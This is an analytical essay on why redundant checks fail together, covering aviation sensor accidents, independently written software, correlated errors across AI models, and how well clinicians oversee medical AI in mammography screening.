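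The stall warning seemed to be a separate channel because it used angle-of-attack sensors instead of the airspeed probes. But to prevent false warnings in slow air, the system treated the angle readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A crew judging their actions by the warning would have been misled both times.

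BEA named the copilot's control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It also compared the accident with 17 events in similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The failure was survivable, as those crews showed, but the confusion was not unique to the crew that crashed.

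Air France's training had prepared pilots for a different kind of failure. In its simulator exercise, the three airspeed readings were wrong by similar amounts, so no alarm sounded, and the pilots had to notice that the indicated speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. They practised this at low altitude and told investigators that it involved little or no surprise. On Flight 447, the readings disagreed at 35,000 feet, at night, and set off a series of alarms.

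### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors

A few months earlier, a shared cause had disabled two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320. The crew of XL Airways flight 888T left Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008 to check the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner. According to AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that both stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

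Both sensors froze in level flight, so they presumably stuck at similar, normal angles. Voting cannot correct this kind of error. If two sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 15, the middle value is 4, and a rule that discards the outlier would discard the only correct reading.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to test the computers' stall protection. The summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled this protection. The crew kept slowing down, the aircraft stalled, and they lost control. All seven people on board died. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew did the test at a relatively low altitude, did not know about the ice, and had little training or experience in such flights.

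*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper about the BEA investigation, points out that the crew were demonstrating the protection instead of checking it. Someone checking a safeguard allows for the possibility of failure, for example by choosing in advance a speed at which to stop the test and leaving enough height to recover. The flight was meant to find faults, and this one was already present. Testing each sensor by itself might also have caught it, since a working vane keeps moving slightly as the airflow changes.

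### Qantas 72: one bad unit and two good ones

Qantas flight 72 had only one faulty data unit, but the flight control software still acted on its data. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three air data inertial reference units supplied its computers with measurements such as speed and angle of attack. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, one unit began sending brief, wrong values, or spikes, for all of its measurements. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

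An earlier ATSB interim report had established that the other two units worked correctly, so the good data outnumbered the bad by two to one. But the computers did not filter out every spike. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get past the software, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre. Aviation Safety Network reproduces the finding that the faulty unit did not flag its data as invalid, so this was a silent failure like the one on flight 1951.

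The weakness was in the software design of the A330's three primary flight control computers. Adding a fourth computer with the same software would not have removed it, nor would adding a fourth source of data if the software handled its readings in the same way.

According to ATSB's report, as quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known case of the flaw causing a nose-down command in more than 28 million flight hours. No manufacturer could realistically find a fault that rare just by flying the aircraft. Somebody would have had to consider what frequent spikes would do, and ATSB found that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully done so. ATSB never discovered what made the unit produce the spikes, but Airbus could still redesign the software because it only had to handle them, whatever their cause.

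### The A320 software update of 2025

A flaw in shared software can also affect a whole fleet. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, suddenly pitched down. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigation record on NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site. JetBlue attributed the pitch-down to the second of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings, in a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

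According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as the aircraft switched from one of these computers to another. If so, the pitch-down occurred just as the redundancy came into use.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, says a software update introduced this susceptibility. The cause of the JetBlue event is less certain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

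Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, even though the trigger was still uncertain, because in the worst case an unwanted movement of the elevator could overstress the aircraft's structure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the work, with three hours of labour for each. Airbus counted around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide and reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 remained to be modified. The repair was quick largely because an unaffected version of the software already existed.

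A particle that corrupts one computer doesn't affect the one beside it, so on an ordinary day such failures may be nearly independent. A solar storm links them by raising the risk to both computers at once. SIDC reports that a storm on 11 November 2025 raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level. At ten times the usual level, if failures rise in proportion, each computer is ten times as likely to fail in a given hour, and two are 100 times as likely to both fail in that hour, even though different particles strike them. The risk also rises for many aircraft at the same time.

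Hospitals that run the same version of an AI model are exposed to the same flaws. A copy on a second server protects them if the first server breaks down, but not if the model is wrong.

### Programs written separately

One way to avoid copying a mistake is N-version programming, in which several teams independently write programs from the same specification for a system that runs them all and chooses a result by vote. This reduces the risk of error only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

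Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They ran each of 27 such programs, all written for the same task, through a million automated tests. Ganssle recounts that a surprising number failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for the problem they had chosen.

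Programmers who work separately can still find the same inputs hard to handle. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that every program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, even though neither program influences the other. The second program is still worth having because it cuts the rate of undetected failure by a factor of 10, but that is far less than the factor of 1,000 that would result if the failures were independent.

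Duplication is easier to justify for physical parts that wear out, because two pumps may wear out in different years. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that such failures are independent, but that the same conclusion does not automatically hold for software. Two programs with the same mistake will both fail on the first input that exposes it.

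Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again. Writing *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, but language models have made extra versions cheap. If the same model writes all of them, though, they may have more in common than programs written by 27 different people.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

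AI models learn from overlapping material and may therefore make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It excluded agreement on correct answers because two good models agree mostly by being right. Errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture. They were also more alike when both models were accurate, so the best models may be the least independent of one another.

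Part of that similarity may be harmless. The researchers point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and when better models are wrong, they may simply tend to give the closer ones. In a clinic, though, an almost correct answer can be the most dangerous kind of error because it's the hardest to spot.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among language models. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one.

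If fifteen models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 95% of questions. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's poor result, because weak models that err independently can also outvote a strong one. The 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared errors. Legal questions differ greatly from scans and patient records, so the rate of shared errors could be higher or lower in medicine.

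### A second model as a second opinion

Suppose a hospital uses two AI models to decide whether a scan shows a disease, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. The table compares what happens in 10,000 cases if the models' errors are independent and if each model is wrong in half of the cases the other gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
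| Models disagree | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1 in 362 | 1 in 38 |

A doctor who assumed the two models' errors were independent would think an agreed answer was almost certainly right, but agreed answers would be wrong about ten times as often as the doctor expected. The second model would still be useful, because one model alone is wrong in 1 case in 20, and a doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly would catch half of those errors.

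Agreement between the models can be a misleading measure of quality. In the table, the models that share errors agree in 95% of cases, and the independent ones agree in only 90.5%. A hospital that chose the pair with fewer disagreements would miss ten times as many errors. It needs to know how often the second model is also wrong when the first is wrong, which it can measure only with cases in which someone has established the right answer by other means. With a 5% error rate, 1,000 such cases would contain only about 50 of the first model's errors.

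More varied mistakes are not enough reason for a hospital to prefer weaker models. If two models are each wrong in 2% of cases and share 80% of their errors, both are wrong in 1.6% of cases. If two weaker models are each wrong in 5% of cases and share 30% of their errors, both are wrong in 1.5%. The weaker pair lets through nearly as many errors but disagrees in 7% of cases instead of 0.8%, so doctors have far more disagreements to resolve.

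Two good models from different developers are probably the safest choice, but buyers may not be able to tell from the product names how different the models are, because two companies can build on the same underlying model. Asking the models different questions may matter just as much. In Shin's radiology tests, a model asked to look for omissions caught them, whereas a second model with the same narrow instruction as the first would have added nothing.

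Models that read the same record also share its mistakes. If someone enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, a third model will agree with the first two. Weighing the patient again would reveal the error, because the scales do not depend on the record.

When the models disagree, someone still has to decide which one is right. A third model could break the tie, but it might make the same error as one of them, and the correct model would be outvoted. The decision usually falls to a doctor, who may also find those cases difficult.

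## Counting the human as an independent check

When a hospital uses a single AI model, the doctor who reviews its output is often the only second channel. The usual argument that this is safe enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI rarely makes a mistake.
2. A clinician reviews its output.
3. The clinician would catch most of its mistakes.
4. So the AI and the clinician will very rarely fail together.

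If the AI misses 2% of cancers and radiologists miss 20%, for instance, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.4%, or 4 of every 1,000 cancers.

The first two premises may well be true. The third depends on how well clinicians do on the cases the AI gets wrong, when they can see its answer. People usually use a figure for how well clinicians do by themselves on ordinary cases. Boeing made a similar substitution when it rated MCAS by how pilots would handle a moving stabilizer, without the alarms that accompanied the real fault.

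### The chance that both miss

The calculation should be:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses | AI missed)

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula holds however closely the two kinds of error are linked, but multiplying 2% by 20% is right only if a clinician is no more likely to miss a cancer that the AI missed than any other cancer.

One reason to doubt that the human is an independent check is that the same cancers tend to be hard for both the reader and the program. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, analysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammography cases with and without a program that marked suspicious areas. The program tended to mark the cancers that readers would have caught anyway and to miss the ones they would also have missed.

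The other reason is that the clinician sees the AI's answer and may defer to it. The beta-factor model can treat shared difficulty as a shared cause, but it does not account for this influence, because one sensor's reading does not influence another's.

It is hard to measure how often people miss what the AI has missed. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and a program misses one cancer in five, a hospital would have to screen more than 80,000 women to collect 100 cancers that the program missed. It would also need another way to identify them. The British trial contained only about 16 such cases, which is why Alberdi and colleagues ran their 2004 experiment with a set of mammograms that included many of the program's failures.

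### What the aid has to gain

The rates from that experiment show how large the two effects can be. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer, and the program correctly marks 800 of the cancers and leaves 200 unmarked. Without the program's marks, readers found 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 46% of those it had left unmarked. At those rates they would miss 80 of the marked cancers and 108 of the unmarked ones, or about 19% of the total. That is close to the miss rate Alberdi and colleagues describe as usual in practice.

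| Assumption about the reader | Share of the 200 unmarked cancers missed | Cancers that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| As good as on an average cancer, without the program | 19% | 38 |
| As good as unaided readers on these cancers | 54% | 108 |
| As good as readers using the program on these cancers | 79% | 158 |

Anyone who based a safety argument on the 19% would expect 38 joint misses, but the true number was 158, about four times as many. Shared difficulty accounts for 70 of the extra 120 misses and the program's influence for the other 50.

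The program can make up for those 50 only among the 800 cancers it marks. Unaided readers already find 90% of these, so to do any good overall, the program would have to help them find more than 50 of the 80 they miss, raising detection by more than 6.25 percentage points. In the experiment, readers with the program found 81% of the marked cancers, compared with 90% for readers without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

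These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases and the rates for unmarked cancers come from just nine cases. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 46% without it. The program would then cause readers to miss 42 additional cancers instead of 50, and the break-even gain would be 5.25 points.

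The fewer cancers a program misses, the less it has to improve detection of the ones it marks. If it leaves a fraction *m* of cancers unmarked and lowers detection of those by *L* points, it has to raise detection of the rest by more than *L* × *m*/(1 − *m*) points to increase detection overall. With *L* at 25, a program that leaves one cancer in 20 unmarked needs a gain of only 1.3 points. But *L* may not stay at 25, because the cancers that a very good program misses are likely to be subtle, and readers who have rarely seen it fail may search less.

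The older programs seem to have had trouble doing as much good as harm outside the laboratory. Alberdi and colleagues' chapter describes a study by Fenton and colleagues (2007) of more than 200,000 women at 43 American centres, which found a negligible improvement in cancer detection and more unnecessary recalls and biopsies. In a laboratory study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the program. When they used it, they found more of the visible cancers it marked and fewer of those it did not.

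### Missing more without trusting the machine

Complacency probably explains some of the extra misses, but it may not explain them all. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe other ways they might happen. A reader may stop searching too soon, or may find a suspicious area and take the lack of a mark from the program as evidence that it is harmless, although the makers meant the marks only to draw attention.

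The third way is harder to notice. A reader who is unsure about a faint shadow might recall the woman for more tests if working alone. With the program, the same reader may lean towards "no recall", expecting it to mark anything worrying. No mark appears and the decision stands. The reader has broken no rule and never changed their mind because of the program, but having it there has altered what they let through. The researchers found that such effects could exist alongside openly reported mistrust of the program.

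The effects also differ between readers. In the British trial, the program made no significant difference on average, but it seemed to help weaker readers with the easier cancers and hinder the best readers with the difficult ones. This is a problem for the third premise, because a hospital that says "the clinician would catch it" is probably counting on its best readers to catch difficult cancers.

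Readers may not know that they have become a poorer check. Only 10 of the 20 readers who used the program in the 2004 experiment completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those 10 thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed about twice as many proportionally.

### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers found

None of this shows that adopting AI makes a screening service less safe. The best evidence that it need not do so comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the trial's final results.

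Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That explains nearly all of the 44% drop in reading workload, since going from 2 readings per woman to 1.1 would be a 45% drop.

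The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. This rate is a screening trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some interval cancers will not have been visible, or even present, at screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
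| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) summarises.

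The interval cancer result is weaker than it looks in the table. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20 as "not meaningfully worse", and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit.

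The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers. Many of the 76 were presumably growing slowly and would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone.

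Even so, "no worse" is an impressive result here, because the AI group needed only one radiologist for nine in ten women. Results from routine screening were also encouraging. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates barely differed. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell. Neither study was randomized, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) cautions that the benefit depends on which AI a service uses and how it fits into the reading process.

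A Korean study bears more directly on the break-even question, because only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. With AI support, radiologists detected cancer at a 13.8% higher rate (5.70 per 1,000 compared with 5.01), and recalls did not change significantly. If they missed more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked, they made up for it by finding more of the ones it marked.

### Why a dependent check can be good enough

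MASAI compared one whole screening arrangement with another. The published results do not show how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had rated as low risk, and the radiologists may have been swayed as much as the readers in 2004 were. Even so, the women could be as safe as before if the AI found enough cancers that people would have missed.

Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 200 of 1,000 cancers and a second radiologist catches half of those, so the pair misses 100. An AI that misses 100 on its own then replaces one of them, and the remaining radiologist is so easily swayed by it that they miss 79 of the same 100. If they also wrongly dismiss 2% of the 900 cancers the AI marks, they miss another 18, for a total of 97. This is slightly better than the result with two radiologists, even though the human check has become very weak. If the AI missed 150 cancers and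 the radiologist's error rates stayed the same, the total would be about 136, and the change would be a mistake.

The quality of the AI and the quality of what it replaces both matter a great deal. In MASAI, the AI replaced a second human reading, which was not an independent check either.

Double reading is one of the most thoroughly studied forms of double checking in medicine. The standard group's two radiologists together found 73.8% of cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures of about 70% to 72%, also with two readers. If two readers with independent errors found 73.8% together, each would find only about 49% alone. Most estimates put radiologists well above that, although studies define sensitivity in different ways. The likely explanation is that the readers' errors overlap because both look at the same image. Neither can find a cancer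 that does not show up on it, just as any number of computers reading an angle-of-attack sensor frozen at the wrong angle would all get the same wrong value.

A second reader can still be worth having. Alberdi and colleagues' chapter cites a 2005 study by Khoo and colleagues in which a second human reader helped more than an early marking program did.

### Guards who rely on each other

People who share a job can also weaken each other's work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Each guard might slacken because the others are there (social shirking). A new guard might secretly be working with the attackers (an example of a common-mode error). And people might take greater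 risks because they feel well protected (overcompensation).

In Sagan's model of shirking, as Bunn (2004) describes it in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one guard working alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would lower that chance by 15% of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

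| Guards | Nobody slackens | Each extra guard costs everyone 15 points | Each extra guard costs everyone 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 0% | 91% |

In both versions the second guard helps, but by about half as much as a planner who ignored shirking would expect. As more guards are added, the benefit levels off in Bunn's version, while in Sagan's, six guards are useless. Nobody had public data to choose between the two. Bunn also pointed out that being in a larger group can make people braver, since some American guards had said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation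 can't show how strongly real guards react to one another.

The UCSF overdose looks much like a case of shirking, because the pharmacist and the nurse each had some reason to think another check had already worked. One case can't show how common this is.

The model applies imperfectly to a clinician and an AI, because the AI's performance does not drop when a clinician is also checking. If an AI detects 75% of cancers with or without a clinician, adding one who catches even a few of the rest reduces the number missed, provided that the clinician does not dismiss the AI's correct findings. But the people who build and buy the AI can become less careful, accepting a weaker model or leaving out a second sensor because they expect a clinician to be watching. The clinician, meanwhile, may watch less closely, assuming that the company has tested its product.

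### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

The chance that a person misses what the AI has missed may also change over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it tends to rise, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues start from Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. Agents make oversight harder still because they produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and they repeatedly stop to ask for permission. After enough of these requests, users approve them with little attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Because developers train models partly on people's reactions, careless approvals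 could reinforce careless work in later models.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. The cockpit experiments show that people monitor reliable automation poorly. The claim that oversight causes a lasting loss of skill is less secure, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. Being out of practice is also a different problem from getting too many requests, which might ease as soon as an agent sent fewer.

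*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested oversight of an agent more directly. In the experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes contained a defect that passed all the tests. People readily spotted the faulty code when a test failed, but when the defect passed every test, they often missed it and were often highly confident that the code was fine.

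Some of them ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A log of their activity would have shown them working on the review. The study does not cover erosion over months or years, but it undermines two easy ways of supporting the third premise: asking reviewers whether they would notice an error, and recording that they looked.

If oversight erodes, the catch rate a hospital measures when it installs an AI will be out of date a few years later. Eroded oversight doesn't necessarily make patients less safe if the AI also improves. Suppose an AI makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 cases and its reviewers catch half of them, so 50 get through. If a later version makes 40 errors in the same number of cases and the reviewers catch only a tenth, 36 get through. Patients are better off even though the reviewers are now nearly useless as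 a check, but only until an update or a new scanner makes the AI worse again.

### When a nominal check is worse than none

A check is nominal when a person signs off on the AI's output but hardly ever changes the outcome. Even a nominal check seems clearly better than nothing. A reviewer who catches only 21% of an AI's misses, like the readers in the 2004 experiment, still helps about one in five of the patients affected.

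A nominal check can do harm when a designer leaves out a better one because of it. Suppose an AI makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 cases. The designer could rely on a human reviewer or add an automatic check that uses separate data and catches 60% of the errors.

| Arrangement | Dangerous errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 90%, as the designer imagines | 10 |
| Reviewer who catches 21%, as happens in practice | 79 |
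| Automatic check and no reviewer | 40 |
| Automatic check and the 21% reviewer | About 32 |

A designer who believes the first row has little reason to add the automatic check, and patients then face the error rate in the second. Removing the reviewer would make the gap impossible to ignore, and if the hospital then had to fill it, errors would fall by about half. Errors are lower still in the last row, provided the reviewer does not become even less vigilant. The harm in this example therefore comes from counting on a 90% catch rate that nobody has measured, not from the reviewer's presence.

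The reviewer may also overrule correct answers. Overruling 1 in 4,800 of the correct results here would add as many errors as the 21 the reviewer catches. But errors are seldom equally bad. If the reviewer's typical mistake is to order an unnecessary scan and the AI's is to miss a tumour, a much higher rate of reviewer mistakes would be worth accepting.

The reviewer's time has other uses. AJMC, a medical news publisher, quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final MASAI results, as saying that the results may justify using AI to relieve radiologists for other work, which might shorten patients' waits. Where radiologists are scarce, an hour of nominal checking can delay the reading of another patient's scan until the next day.

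How far a screening service could replace human readers with AI is uncertain. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But two radiologists also read every examination without seeing the AI's results, and a consensus conference considered the examinations that the AI flagged. Because no woman depended on the AI alone, the result is better evidence for replacing the first readers than for removing people entirely.

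There are good reasons to keep even a weak human check. A clinician may have information that the AI lacks, such as a symptom or an older scan from another hospital. Clinicians also report many errors that the manufacturer would otherwise never hear about. Without the reviewer, the AI becomes an obvious single point of failure. That is safe only if someone has shown that the AI fails rarely enough, given the harm it can do, or that another safeguard will catch the failure in time.

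Removing the human reviewer therefore looks safer than keeping a nominal check in fairly narrow conditions, when the reviewer sees nothing that the AI has not seen, rarely corrects it, sometimes makes its output worse, and either prevents a better safeguard or is badly needed elsewhere. These conditions might hold for someone reading their ten-thousandth normal chest X-ray, but not for a nurse approving a drug dose at the bedside, who can see the patient and count the tablets.

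A hospital can also keep the person in the process but stop counting them as an independent check, much as the FAA did with the pilots of the redesigned 737 MAX.

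## Measures that keep people and machines checking each other

A hospital can try to make its clinicians better at checking AI, even if it doesn't count them as an independent check, and it can test whether it has succeeded. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and therefore needs testing like any other part of the system. Psychologists have tried a number of remedies on pilots, airport screeners and students, but far fewer have been tried on clinicians using AI at work.

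### Giving the task back for a while

In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitoring steady automation caught only a third of its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried to improve on this by having people briefly do the automated task themselves. Participants did a similar set of three tasks, with the gauges automated, in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly up to then took over. Everyone else kept the automation throughout.

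All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit would last in a working day.

This measure left people without the automation for ten minutes in 90. That matters little when the task is reading gauges, but more when an AI finds cancers that people miss. Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly means less time without the automation, but a hospital would first have to find out who they are.

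Rest breaks are even cheaper, but may not help. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports a simulated baggage-screening task in which one group of airport screeners took a ten-minute break after 20 minutes and another worked for an hour without one. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks did not improve detection, but they made the work less unpleasant, which is a good reason to have them.

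### Planting known cases

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so as an AI makes fewer errors, people become more likely to miss each one. Airport screeners have the same problem with bombs. Many airport X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags, and gives the screener immediate feedback. This gives screeners more targets to find and lets managers score their performance.

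*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. It used four years of data from one European airport, including about 1.2 million planted images. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing, or a pass rate of about 85%.

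The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they were too high, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. This may be partly because some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images that showed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

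A hospital could avoid most of these flaws by using complete scans from former patients whose diagnosis is known, instead of pasting tumours onto healthy scans. It could then also include healthy scans to measure false alarms, which the airport's system could not do.

None of this shows that planting cases improves detection. Chen and Howe (2016) hoped it would. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they had volunteers with no medical training search noisy images for a target, which was a rotated letter T in one experiment and a blurred disc in another. Under the usual arrangement, two people searched each image, and 4% of images contained the target. Under the new one, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target, raising the share to 44%.

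With the extra targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. They had mostly become more willing to say "yes", and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling a target from the background. In the first experiment, they took much longer to clear an image, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. Chen and Howe had planned a follow-up clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

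Saying "yes" more readily can still be worthwhile. Suppose that 10,000 mammograms include 60 with cancer, and that planted cases raise the detection rate by five percentage points and the false-alarm rate by one. Screening would find three more cancers and recall about 99 more healthy women, or 33 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the women who are recalled.

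Short bursts of frequent targets have worked somewhat better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing searchers down and having them search in pairs. Only the bursts worked, and they too increased false alarms. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of cervical cancer screeners and airport screeners, in which bursts did improve people's ability to tell targets from background. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so a department would have to keep repeating the bursts.

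A planted case for a clinician who reviews an AI's output has to include a mistake by the AI. A cancer that the AI has marked correctly doesn't test whether the clinician catches the AI's errors. Real misses are the best material but are scarce, so hospitals that use the same model could share a collection of them and show each case to each clinician only once.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for checking scientific work done with AI. The reviewer works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and compares performance under neutral instructions and under instructions to look for errors. With clinicians, that comparison would help distinguish errors they cannot see from those they don't look for. The procedure comes from an organic chemistry exercise and would need separate validation for patient care.

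### How many planted cases are enough

If a clinician detects a proportion *p* of *n* planted cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 cases and 80% detected, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/100), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The table is calculated for a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, of which 2.9% are planted, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied.

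| Planted cases | 95% margin if 80% are detected | Working days to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points | 17 |
| 100 | 8 points | 69 |
| 400 | 4 points | 276 |
| 1,600 | 2 points | 1,103 |

Detecting a decline in performance is harder than measuring performance once, because it requires comparing two uncertain measurements. If a radiologist finds 80 of 100 planted cases one year and 70 of 100 the next, the difference could be due to chance.

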